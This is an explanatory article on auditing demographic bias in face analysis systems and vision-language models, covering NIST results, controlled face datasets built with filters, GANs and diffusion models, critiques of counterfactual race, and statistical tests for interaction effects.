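There is fairly good evidence that changing skin tone alone would correct only a minority of the errors, and that several features associated with skin tone account for more. This evidence comes from employees of companies whose products the audits had criticised, but they published their methods in detail. The systems still get just as many darker-skinned women wrong, but the finding affects how to fix the errors. Adding photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data may achieve little if nearly all the women in them have long hair and make-up.

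### Faces whose owners stated their gender and race

The audits so far relied on other people's judgments of gender and skin tone. *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024) instead used 1,492 photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. The photographs showed neutral expressions and came from seven collections made for psychology research. Everyone in them had identified as a man or a woman, because the collections offered no other labels.

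Between December 2022 and May 2023, the researchers ran the photographs through four gender classifiers. Amazon's Rekognition was correct for 98.4% of them, Kairos for 96.3%, Face++ for 93.2% and Deepface, an open-source program, for 72.5%. All four were least accurate on Black women. Deepface classified only about 20% of Black women as women, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

An audit of gender alone would have found no statistically significant gap in the two most accurate systems, Kairos and Rekognition. But accuracy differed by race among women in all four systems, and among men in none. An audit of race alone would have found a difference but wrongly suggested that it affected men too. The error counts are small for the two most accurate systems. Kairos took 16 of 180 Black women for men (8.9%) and 6 of 151 Black men for women (4.0%).

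Owens and colleagues also used face averaging, a technique from psychology, to show the errors visually. Software marks 106 points on each face, warps the faces so that the points line up, and then averages the pixels. For each system, the researchers averaged the correctly labelled faces separately from the incorrectly labelled ones. The average face of Black women whom Kairos labelled as women has lighter skin than that of Black women it labelled as men. Among Black men, the average face is lighter for those it labelled as women.

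The researchers conclude that darker skin underlies the errors on Black women. An average picture shows only what a group of faces has in common, so this conclusion does not necessarily contradict the IBM and Amazon results, though it may appear to. The women Kairos misclassified as men may also have had different face shapes or less make-up, and any of these differences could have caused the errors. Owens and colleagues mention face shape and facial hair as further possibilities. They judged the averages by eye, and one average combines just six faces.

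The pictures may be more useful for explaining bias to people. In an online experiment, 223 Black participants judged the Kairos results more biased when they saw them as average faces than as numbers. Among 228 mostly white participants, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Two ways to mismatch a face

A system that classifies gender badly does not necessarily match faces badly. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) notes that some popular photo collections with gender labels do not record who is in each picture, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a system recognises two pictures of the same person.

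Face matching can fail in two ways. In a false match, the system treats pictures of two different people as the same person, so a stranger might unlock someone's phone or travel on their passport. In a false non-match, it rejects two pictures of the same person, so a traveller might have to wait for a manual check.

The two errors have partly different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False non-matches depend heavily on photo quality. Weak lighting can underexpose dark skin, strong lighting can wash out fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall and very short people at an angle. False matches occur even between excellent photos. They become more common in a group when the software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from that group, which can happen if its training data included too few people from the group.

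A small rise in those scores can cause many more false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve, and the cut-off for "same person" is four standard deviations above one group's average. About 3 pairs in 100,000 will then match by mistake. If strangers in a second group score one standard deviation higher, the same cut-off is only three standard deviations above their average, and about 135 pairs in 100,000 will match by mistake, more than 40 times as many.

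If two pictures of the same person also score higher in the second group, that group might have fewer false non-matches. It would then face more of the security risk, and the first group would face more of the inconvenience.

NIST measures false match rates for 50 subgroups, formed by combining five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It compares faces of different people from the same subgroup, using a cut-off that gives each algorithm an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It publishes the lowest and highest subgroup rates for every algorithm.

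Some of its other figures are averages that could conceal a problem. The ratio of women's to men's false match rates is a geometric mean over 25 combinations of region and age. If there were only two combinations, with ratios of 4 and 1/4, the mean would be √(4 × 1/4) = 1, the same as if women and men had equal rates in both. For false non-matches, the best and worst rates in NIST's summary compare regions of birth only, so they cannot show whether older women from one region have an especially high rate.

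NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images from government databases. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates for Asian and Black American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Black American women often had the highest rates. The American police photographs were labeled by race, but the other images were labeled only by country of birth, so NIST used 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable stand-in for race.

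Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, quotes an example from NIST's 2022 follow-up. At a cut-off where 1 in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50 match by mistake, about 1 in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over do, which is roughly 700 times the rate. These two subgroups are extremes, and the typical difference is much smaller. The higher rate also applies only when both people are older Nigerian women, and an impostor of another sex, age or origin would be much easier to reject. Still, this subgroup is the closest to the job applicant in her sixties from the earlier sections, and an audit that compared only women with men would not identify it.

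Searches raise the stakes. When police compare one photograph with a whole database, a false match can put an innocent person on a list of candidates for further investigation. If the software makes N separate comparisons with strangers, each with a false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

With 10,000 people in the database and a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 26%. If the rate is ten times higher for another group, the chance is about 95%. Both figures assume that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph. An operator would normally choose a stricter cut-off for a search of that size, but using the same cut-off for everybody would still leave the groups with unequal false match rates. NIST warns that some search algorithms do not compare the photograph with each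 database entry separately, so this calculation does not apply to them and they need their own tests.

Demographic disparities persist in newer algorithms, according to NIST's latest one-to-one results, which Singal (2026) reported in September in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

### Whose age do the estimators get wrong?

Age estimators also do worst on a subgroup of African women in NIST's tests. In *FATE*, a presentation of the results, Hanaoka (2025) reports that the average error for people aged 14 to 30 in good-quality photographs from immigration applications ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Errors were generally larger for women than for men.

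The gap between these two extremes doesn't by itself show that sex and region interact, because their separate effects could add up to it. But in the full report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which NIST keeps updating, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) find that accuracy depends strongly on the algorithm, sex, region of birth, age and image quality, and on interactions among these factors.

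The choice of algorithm can matter more than the gap between those two subgroups. In the August 2025 update, which gives results for people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from Regula Forensics was off by an average of 2.2 years on application photographs, and one from Hangzhuo AIlu by 5.9. Errors also vary with the source of the photographs. The algorithm inbut-000 was off by an average of 2.8 years on American police photographs and 10.5 years on visa photographs taken in Mexico. The two sets show different people and were taken differently, so either difference, or both, could explain the larger error.

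Average errors also do not show whether people were judged too old or too young, which determines who passes an age check. Many shops and websites could use a rule such as Challenge 25, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove their age in another way. The serious mistake under this rule is judging a teenager to be over 25, and an average error does not show how often that happens.

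Age estimation is improving quickly. The lowest average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in NIST's first new report a decade later. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that both average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. The best of them, from Dermalog, had a false positive rate of 1.7% under Challenge 25. A buyer would still need results for each subgroup, because Hanaoka and colleagues found that no algorithm was best for everyone and that rankings changed with sex, age and region of birth.

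## How can one feature of a face be changed while the rest stays fixed?

Error rates on police and visa photographs can show which groups fare worst, but the photographs differ in so many ways that the rates rarely show why. To find out whether a model responds to race, age or a smile, researchers need pictures that differ only in that feature. They have retouched portraits, generated faces with AI and compared real faces that people rated in advance, but each method leaves some unwanted differences.

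### What ordinary photographs mix together

FairFace (108,501 pictures) and UTKFace (23,708) are collections of everyday face photographs labelled for race, gender and age but, as Hausladen and colleagues point out, not for facial expression. FairFace balances the number of people across seven racial categories, but not how often they smile, how the light falls or which way they face.

Suppose a smile makes a model 20 percentage points more likely to call anyone friendly, and age has no effect on its answers. If 70% of the young people and 40% of the old people in a collection of photos smile, the model will call the young friendly more often by (0.70 − 0.40) × 20 = 6 percentage points. Auditors comparing the two groups would report age bias, although the difference comes entirely from smiling.

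Balakrishnan and colleagues found such imbalances in two large sets of web photographs and in their copy of the parliamentary portraits. The women tended to be younger and have longer hair, and the men were more likely to smile. Hair length also varied with skin tone among people of the same gender.

Statistical adjustment can remove a feature's influence only if someone has recorded that feature, and nobody can record every feature. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) reports that software could still tell men from women after the researchers hid various combinations of colour, people, objects and background. The paper calls it futile to try to control for every possible difference.

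### Beauty filters on studio portraits

Retouching a real photograph leaves most of it unchanged. For *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) started with portraits of 462 people from two research collections, the Chicago Face Database and FACES. The people in them have neutral expressions, identical clothing and plain backgrounds. The researchers ran every portrait through a popular selfie app's beauty filter, which alters skin tone and reshapes the eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. This gave them 924 pictures in matched pairs.

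In a test of the filter, 2,748 people each rated ten pictures on seven-point scales. They did not know about the filter and never saw both the original and the filtered picture of the same person. With the filter, the median attractiveness rating rose for 96.1% of the people pictured and fell for none.

When Gulati and colleagues later showed these pairs to vision-language models in *Beauty and the Bias*, they described attractiveness as the only difference within a pair, with "minimal confounds". The raters' answers from the earlier study suggest that this is too generous:

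| Sitters | Mean gain in attractiveness (points) | Mean change in apparent age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 1.18 | −2.3 |
| Middle-aged | 1.57 | −11.0 |
| Older | 1.38 | −7.7 |
| Women | 1.53 | −6.9 |
| Men | 1.34 | −4.9 |

If a model prefers the filtered picture of a 50-year-old, it may be responding to the face looking 11 years younger. The test then measures several changes at once, and the mix differs between groups, even if looking younger is part of looking more attractive to many people. In the human study, attractiveness predicted ratings of intelligence and trustworthiness much better than apparent age did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may weigh the two differently.

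The filter also raised women's attractiveness more than men's. If each extra point of attractiveness made a model 5 percentage points more likely to answer "confident", whatever the person's gender, the filter would add 1.53 × 5 = 7.7 percentage points for women and 1.34 × 5 = 6.7 for men. A researcher who compared only those two totals might wrongly conclude that attractiveness matters more for women, when the difference came from the filter raising their attractiveness more.

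The filter affected how people perceived race, but it did not make racial groups harder to tell apart, even though earlier research found that filters make faces more uniform. Raters' guesses matched the sitter's recorded ethnicity about 4 percentage points more often after filtering.

### Generated faces that change step by step

A filter cannot show the same person as a man and a woman, or as Black and white, so researchers have used generated faces, often from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores how real the picture looks. After training, a small change to the numbers produces a small change in the face.

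Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used this to build the set that Hausladen and colleagues later named CausalFace. They generated 100,000 faces and had a classifier label each one's race and gender. Then they found the flat boundary that best separates the number lists of "women" from those of "men". The direction at right angles to this boundary, n, is the one that changes apparent gender most directly. If z is the list for one face, the list for an altered face is

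z′ = z + a × n

where a sets the size of the change. The same procedure gives directions for race, age and smiling.

The directions can overlap. Balakrishnan and colleagues, who developed an earlier version of the method, found that shortening a face's hair also made it look more masculine. They corrected this by removing the part of the hair direction h that points along the gender direction g. For two features, the corrected direction is

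h′ = h − [(h · g) / (g · g)] × g

If each face is described by two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), removing the part of h that lies along g gives h′ = (0, 4). Moving a face along h′ doesn't change its first number, so its gender score stays the same. This works only to the extent that straight lines describe how people see faces, so the researchers also asked people to rate the altered faces.

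Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided using classifiers to label faces, because a classifier that associates women with long hair would build that association into the gender direction. Liang and colleagues accepted that risk, using classifiers for race and gender and relying on human checks afterwards. One person judged whether the faces looked realistic and matched the intended race and gender, which reduced 1,000 starting faces, or seeds, to 300. The team then picked 100 that differed clearly in shape. Nine people rated each finished picture for each feature being checked, such as age, expression and skin tone, and their ratings followed the intended changes about equally well in every group.

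Each seed appears in six versions: an Asian, a Black and a white man, and an Asian, a Black and a white woman. Each version has 30 pictures: one neutral frontal picture, nine that vary age, nine that vary the smile, seven that vary lighting and four that vary head position. Hausladen and colleagues used all 18,000 pictures (100 seeds × 6 versions × 30 pictures). The six versions look like different people, but they share features such as facial proportions, clothing and background as far as the generator allows.

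Changing one feature of a face does not leave everything else perfectly fixed. Hausladen and colleagues noticed that brightness varied slightly with smiling, and correcting this hardly affected their results. They did not correct differences in the backgrounds, which tend to be slightly darker for women than for men, and are lightest for Asian faces and darkest for white ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can alter unintended features and that the problem grows when several features change at once. This makes intersectional research harder, because turning a white man into a Black woman changes both race and gender.

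CausalFace also leaves out some combinations of features by design. Its older faces have only one expression, so it can show an unsmiling Black woman in her sixties, like the job applicant in the earlier sections, but not the same woman smiling. Researchers can use it to test the effects of age and smiling separately within each group, but not whether a smile helps older women less than younger ones.

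The generator may also be biased towards some groups. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) tested the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a widely used GAN, on two sets of faces and found that the discriminator consistently gave white faces higher scores. Brightness and lighter skin explained only part of the difference. A generator learns from its discriminator's scores, so it might produce more convincing faces for white people than for other groups. CausalFace was made with a different GAN, EG3D, which may not have this bias, but checking how realistic the faces are in each group would be a sensible precaution.

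### Whole scenes made from captions

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps while following a caption, can place matched people in realistic settings. But changing "Hispanic female doctor" to "Asian male doctor" in the caption may also change the room. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, addressed this with a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt. As a diffusion model works, it maps which parts of the picture each word of the caption affects, and Prompt-to-Prompt shares these maps between captions to keep the layout similar. Sharing them for too many steps can prevent a necessary change, such as a different build, so the team varied the number of steps at random and made 100 candidates for every caption.

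Each caption combined one of 260 occupations with a pair of attributes: race and gender, race and a physical characteristic such as age or body size, or gender and a physical characteristic. The team kept 170,832 of 5.4 million candidate images, about 3%. In a sample of the race and gender images, the last stage of filtering raised the share that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

In an earlier paper, *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023), the same team (Howard, Madasu and colleagues) inspected 100 generated images for each combination of race and gender. When the caption specified a Middle Eastern woman, the generator failed to produce a woman 12% of the time, but it never failed to produce a Middle Eastern man. For white people, the failure rates were 3% for women and 4% for men. Such failures can make bias look smaller than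 it is. If a model's answers for Middle Eastern men and women really differ by 20 points, but 12% of the images labelled as women show men, the measured gap will be only 0.88 × 20 = 17.6 points.

The last stage of filtering in the later paper removes many such images, but it probably also favours people who look typical of their group, because the team used CLIP to discard sets in which it could not detect the intended attributes often enough. CLIP was also one of the six models the team later tested. The images vary only two attributes at a time, so they cannot hold both race and gender fixed while varying age or body size. They allow a comparison of older women with younger women, for example, but not of older Black women with younger Black women.

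Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, made a much smaller set, called PAIRS, by hand. They used the image generator Midjourney to make 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, for 200 images in total. Twenty scenes leave the person's occupation unclear. For example, someone in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse. Another twenty show everyday activities, and the other ten show behavior that could look criminal or innocent, such as opening a window.

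Fraser and Kiritchenko checked every image and accepted small background differences that seemed irrelevant to a human observer. They argue that if such differences make a model more biased, that is also a problem. This is a reasonable criticism of the model, but it does not help find the cause of the bias. Small random differences tend to cancel out over many scenes, but a generator that regularly gave white people slightly tidier rooms would produce a false race effect no matter how many scenes were used.

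Gulati and colleagues prefer filtered photographs to generated people because image generators reproduce social stereotypes. A picture meant to show an unattractive woman may also contain whatever the generator associates with unattractive women. The researchers' photo pairs avoid this problem, but race and gender cannot vary within a pair.

### Real faces rated for how typical they look

The fourth method uses unaltered photographs. The Chicago Face Database includes ratings of prototypicality, or how typical a face looks of its racial group. Researchers can use these to compare two Black women whose faces differ in typicality. Because both women have the same race and gender labels, a difference in a model's answers cannot come from the labels alone. An audit that only compares Black with white people would miss differences within each group.

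These are real faces in standard studio conditions, with no filter or generator. But faces that look more typical may also have darker skin, different hair or a different apparent age, so researchers have to separate these influences statistically. The result is a correlation, which is weaker evidence about causes than a successful edit of a single face.

The raters also matter, because people who grew up in different places may have different ideas of a typical face. The database's portraits from India come with separate ratings by Indian and American judges. Gulati and colleagues (2024) used only the American ratings for their set of 462 people, to match the rest of the collection. This keeps the scale consistent but makes American judgment the standard for every face.

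### Does the extra control change the findings?

Hausladen and colleagues ran the same analysis on CausalFace and on photographs of adults from FairFace (38,744) and UTKFace (14,630). In CausalFace, CLIP's associations with Black women changed with age in a distinctive way, but this pattern was not evident in the two collections of ordinary photographs.

They conclude that uncontrolled smiles, lighting and poses had hidden it. In support of this, they found that when they changed one feature at a time, smiling affected CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age.

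However, the pattern might be an artefact of the generated faces. If the generator ages Black women differently from other people, for example by also changing their hair, CausalFace would show a pattern that real photographs lack. The researchers found that CausalFace resembles the two real collections on several overall measures of bias, but similar averages don't show that a pattern specific to ageing Black women is real. Random differences in smile and lighting should also largely average out over thousands of photographs, although the age comparison used only part of each collection to keep the ages balanced. Studio portraits of Black women of all ages, taken with the same expression and lighting, would be a good way to decide between the two explanations.

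Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that uncontrolled features distort measurements in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They studied four widely used collections of real scenes with gender labels. They first trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from a single aspect of the picture, such as a list of the objects in it or the background with the person blacked out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

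| Information used | COCO-gender | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.3% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| Background | 60.9% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| Colour | 56.3% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Lighting | 51.0% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 60.1% |

Next they altered these features slightly and measured bias again. For chatbots, they asked questions such as whether the person was selfish, then subtracted the share of women who got a "yes" from the share of men who did. Hiding just 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one chatbot, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average. On COCO-gender, blurring the background weakly changed it by 166%. Changing the brightness mostly had little effect, as expected if lighting is nearly unrelated to gender in most of these collections.

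The percentage changes are ambiguous because they ignore direction. If a model answers "yes" for 30% of men and 28% of women, the gap is 2 points, and a change of 166% could mean that it grows to 5.3 points or that it reverses to 1.3 points in favour of women. Small gaps also produce large percentages, although the researchers left out gaps below half a point. The ranking of models changed too, which is a more practical sign of trouble. When the researchers hid objects in FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased chatbot to the second most biased.

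This shows that the scores depend on scenery. Which score best reflects the response to gender is still unclear, because blurring may also remove useful information. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection without such features, so they recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when the scenery changes. By their reasoning, a steady gap of 5 points is more trustworthy than a gap of 3 points that halves when the background is blurred.

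They tested only gender and used full scenes. The distortion may be smaller in tightly cropped faces, which contain few objects, but colour, hair and some background remain.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

All this assumes that race can be changed while everything else stays the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2018) rejects this assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. Under a common definition, a decision is discriminatory if it would have been different had the person been of another race, all else being equal. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this treats race as a separate trait that can be switched on and off. As a social category, race consists partly of the things the definition holds equal, such as a person's history, their place in society and the meanings others attach to their appearance.

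When researchers edit a generated image of a white woman to make her Black, they must decide whether to change her hair too. If they leave it straight, they test a Black woman with hair more typical of white women. If they make it tightly curled, they change two features, and a critic may call the hair a confound. The right choice depends on what one takes race to include, so better software cannot settle it.

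Kohler-Hausmann also argues that a measured effect cannot by itself show why a difference in treatment is wrong. Suppose a model rates natural Black hairstyles as unprofessional but ignores skin tone. A test that holds hair fixed would find no race effect. Many people would still call the model discriminatory because of what the hairstyles mean in a particular society, which the test leaves out.

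Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart (2021) apply similar concerns to machine learning in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. To ask what would have happened if someone had been a different race, we have to imagine an alternative world and say which features it shares with ours. The question has no definite answer without a stated view of what race is. They do not reject all such reasoning, but want researchers to state and defend these assumptions.

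Researchers who build image sets can reasonably reply that they never change anyone's race. Balakrishnan and colleagues rely on what onlookers see in a generated face, and Howard and colleagues likewise write of perceived race and perceived gender. A model receives only pixels, and researchers can change those to see whether its answer changes. They are then testing whether the model responds to the cues by which people recognise race.

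This reply is convincing when a test finds an effect, but less so when it finds nothing, because the model may still respond to hair, clothing or other cues that the researchers held fixed. Two teams that use different cues to represent race may also get different results without either making a mistake, so each needs to report exactly what it changed.

Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that ordinary photographs still reveal unequal results in the population they depict, even if they cannot identify the cause. For example, if cameras underexpose dark skin and a hiring model marks down dim photographs, a test with equal lighting will find no race effect, but Black applicants will still get lower scores.

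## Which statistics show that a cue works differently across groups?

Even with perfectly matched pictures, a smile almost never raises two groups' scores by the same amount. Researchers therefore have to show that the difference between the two increases is larger than chance would produce, which takes far more data than showing that smiling affects scores at all. Several common measures of bias don't test this difference directly, and some of them grow by chance alone as the number of subgroups rises.

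### The difference of differences

In the invented example from the first section, smiling raised the share of "confident" answers from 50% to 70% for older white men and from 50% to 55% for older Black women. The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

(70 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 15 percentage points

Suppose the rates come from 400 different people, 100 in each of four cells (smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women). Another 400 people would give slightly different rates. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a rate p among n independent faces, it is

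√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p near 50% and n = 100, the standard error for each cell is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The difference of differences contains the errors of all four cells. If these errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined standard error is √(5² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = 10 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from −5 to 35 points. The 15-point interaction could therefore be due to chance, or the true interaction could be twice as large.

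The main effect, the average effect of smiling across both groups, is easier to measure than the interaction. Its estimate uses all 200 smiling faces and all 200 unsmiling ones, so its standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 points. Because standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many faces. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many.

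Gelman (2023) calculates in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that an ordinary study with the standard errors above has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 14 points but only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction of 7 points. If the interaction is statistically significant, the estimate will average about 24 points, more than three times the true value, because only an overestimate can be large enough to reach significance.

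The factor of sixteen applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, if a cue adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. If the cue adds 30 and 10 points, the interaction is as large as the main effect and needs four times the data. If it adds 40 and 0, the interaction needs no more data than the main effect. When a cue helps one group and hurts the other, like the glasses in the earlier example, the interaction can be easier to detect than the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* therefore sorts interactions into 12 types and recommends sample sizes based on their shape.

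A common shortcut is to test the cue separately in each group and report an interaction if it is significant in only one of them. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the reasons so many underpowered studies seem to find interactions. Suppose smiling adds 20 points for men and 10 for women, with 100 faces per cell. Each effect has a standard error of about 7 points, so the men's is significant and the women's is not. But the two effects differ by only 10 points, with a standard error of 10, which is weak evidence of any difference. The blog mainly suspects p-hacking, or trying different splits of the data until one is significant. Face research allows many such splits, since every photograph has an age, a skin tone, a hairstyle and an expression.

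### Interaction terms and repeated faces

The same test can take the form of a regression:

y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G) + error

Here y is the model's answer, S is 1 for a smiling face and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 for an older Black woman and 0 for an older white man. In the smiling example, b₀ = 50, b₁ = 20, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = −15. The interaction is b₃, which is negative because smiling helps older Black women less than older white men. A regression can also easily adjust for other recorded features, such as brightness. For yes-or-no answers, researchers often use logistic regression. It works with odds, so its interaction can differ from the one in percentage points, as with the ratios discussed earlier.

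b₁ is the effect of smiling for men only, because G is 0 for them, but it is easy to misread as the average effect. A reader's comment on Gelman's post describes a study of patient safety in hospitals that made this mistake. Its coefficient for leadership was about +1 and the interaction with large hospitals was about −1. The study concluded that leadership mattered, and mattered more in small hospitals, but the estimated effect in large hospitals was roughly zero. Gelman recommends coding the two values of each variable as −0.5 and +0.5. With this coding, b₁ in the smiling example is the average effect, 12.5 points, and b₃ is still −15.

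So far, every answer has concerned a different face. In practice, researchers ask about each face many times, and those answers resemble one another. If m answers about the same face have a correlation of ρ, then n answers in total are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 faces per cell, 12 questions about each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 answers are worth about 185. The standard error of the interaction is then 7.4 points, not the 2.9 that one would get by treating all the answers as independent.

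Treating repeated measurements from the same person as independent can change a conclusion about interactions. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, race and gender interacted (p < 0.001). After averaging each speaker's results, they found separate effects of race and gender but no good evidence of an interaction. They note that there may still be an interaction that the data can't show.

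A mixed-effects model keeps all the answers but allows for the repetition:

y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G) + u_face + v_prompt + error

The term u_face is a particular face's general tendency to get the answer "confident", and v_prompt is the same tendency for a particular wording of the question. These are random effects, so the software estimates how much faces and wordings vary and accounts for this when calculating the uncertainty of b₃. If the same face appears with and without a smile, the effect of smiling may also vary from face to face. The model then needs another random effect for that variation, or it will overstate the certainty of the result.

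In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used a mixed-effects model to study whether vision-language models write more uniform stories about some people than others. Four models wrote 50 stories for each of 40 faces, and the researchers measured how similar the stories were for pairs of faces. They gave each pair a random effect because some pairs produce more similar stories than others. To test whether prototypicality mattered more in one group, they fitted the model with and without an interaction term and used a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would.

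The analysis probably still understates the uncertainty, because a separate random effect for each pair does not account for pairs that share a face. Ten faces make 45 pairs, and each face belongs to nine of them, so one unusual face can affect nine pairs at once.

Repetition becomes an advantage when the same face appears both with and without the cue. The researcher can then calculate the change for each face and compare the average change between groups. If one answer has a standard deviation of σ, and the two answers about a face have a correlation of r, the change has a variance of

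2σ²(1 − r)

If r = 0, pairing leaves the interaction's standard error in the smiling example at 10 points. If r = 0.8, the standard error falls to 4.5 points, the same reduction as using five times as many faces. In the CausalFace set of generated faces, the versions for different races and genders also share a seed, so researchers can calculate a complete difference of differences for each of the 100 seeds and average the results.

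### How one large study tested for interactions

Gulati and colleagues used a different procedure to test whether attractiveness affected seven vision-language models more for some groups than others. They used the 462 pairs of original and filtered portraits described earlier and 91 scenarios, such as "confident or insecure" and "doctor or nurse".

They first gave each picture a score. In every scenario, they designated one answer as the "stereotyped choice", which was the flattering one for most of the character traits. A model answered each question 12 times, using three random seeds for each of four orderings. The score is the share of those answers that match the stereotyped choice. If that choice is "confident", 9 "confident" answers out of 12 give a score of 0.75.

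Next they compared the scores of the original and filtered pictures in each scenario, using a Kruskal–Wallis test. This test ranks all the scores from lowest to highest and checks whether one set of pictures has higher ranks. For two sets, ignoring a correction for ties,

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (R₁²/n₁ + R₂²/n₂) − 3(N + 1)

where N is the total number of pictures, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sets, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of their ranks. If two original pictures score 0.2 and 0.4 and two filtered ones score 0.6 and 0.8, the rank sums are 3 and 7, and H = 2.4. With larger sets, an H above 6.63 corresponds to p < 0.01, and Gulati and colleagues counted any such scenario as biased.

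To test for an interaction with gender, they calculated H for the filter separately for the women's and men's pictures in each scenario, which gave 91 pairs of H values for each model. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 91 differences by size and adds up the ranks separately for scenarios where H was larger for women and those where it was larger for men. The two sums total 4,186, so each should be around 2,093 if gender makes no difference. They also made such comparisons between age groups and between racial groups.

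Making many comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For instance, six racial categories form 15 pairs, so an overall threshold of 0.01 would become about 0.0007 for each pair.

The procedure's rank tests do not assume that the scores follow a bell curve, and a tendency that recurs across dozens of scenarios is more convincing than one striking result. But the procedure does not measure an interaction in the sense of a difference of differences.

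The Kruskal–Wallis test is likely to be too cautious in detecting the filter's effect, because it treats the original and filtered pictures as unrelated although they show the same people. Suppose the filter changes one of the 12 answers to "confident" for a quarter of the faces and has no other effect. About 115 scores would rise and none would fall, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the average would rise by only 0.02, and if the scores are widely spread, the test would probably miss it.

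The separate tests of gender, age and race bias err the other way, because Gulati and colleagues pooled original and filtered pictures, so every person counts twice. If both pictures of a person always received the same score, H would be about twice as large as it should be. About 7% of tests for gender, 10% for the three age groups and 18% for the six racial groups would then come out significant by chance, instead of 1%. Many of the H values for gender are in the hundreds and would still be significant if halved, but some borderline results might not be.

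Significance also doesn't measure the size of a difference, and with 924 pictures even a tiny difference can be significant. The model Phi3.5 chose "accepting" over "racist" with an average score of 1.00 for filtered pictures and 0.99 for originals, which gave p < 0.001. For "confident" over "insecure", the averages were 0.90 and 0.43. Both count equally in the study's headline figure, the average percentage of scenarios that were biased, which is 83.8% in the results and 86.2% in the abstract. A model with many tiny biases could therefore have a higher percentage than one with a few very large ones.

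H depends on how much the scores overlap as well as on how far they move, so it does not measure the size of an effect either. For DeepSeek, the filter raised the score for "friendly" by 15 points and for "professional" by 14, yet H was 72 for the first trait and 187 for the second. If the filter added 10 points for both women and men, but the men's scores were already more spread out, H would be larger for women and the Wilcoxon test could indicate an interaction that does not exist in percentage points. H also has no direction, so a filter that raised women's scores by 12 points and lowered men's by 12 could give the same H for both, and the procedure would miss the interaction. This last problem probably matters little for the character traits, where the filter nearly always helped.

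Finally, the Wilcoxon test treats the 91 scenarios as independent, but they all use the same faces and some overlap, such as "confident or insecure" and "secure or insecure", or "neat or sloppy" and "neat freak or slob". The result for gender would probably hold even after accounting for this, because H was larger for women in nearly every scenario. Even if the 91 scenarios were worth only 13 independent ones, the probability that H would be larger for the same gender in all 13 by chance is 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 1 in 4,000. This calculation concerns only the choice of scenarios, however. If the filter happened to work unusually well on these particular women, the error would affect every scenario and every model.

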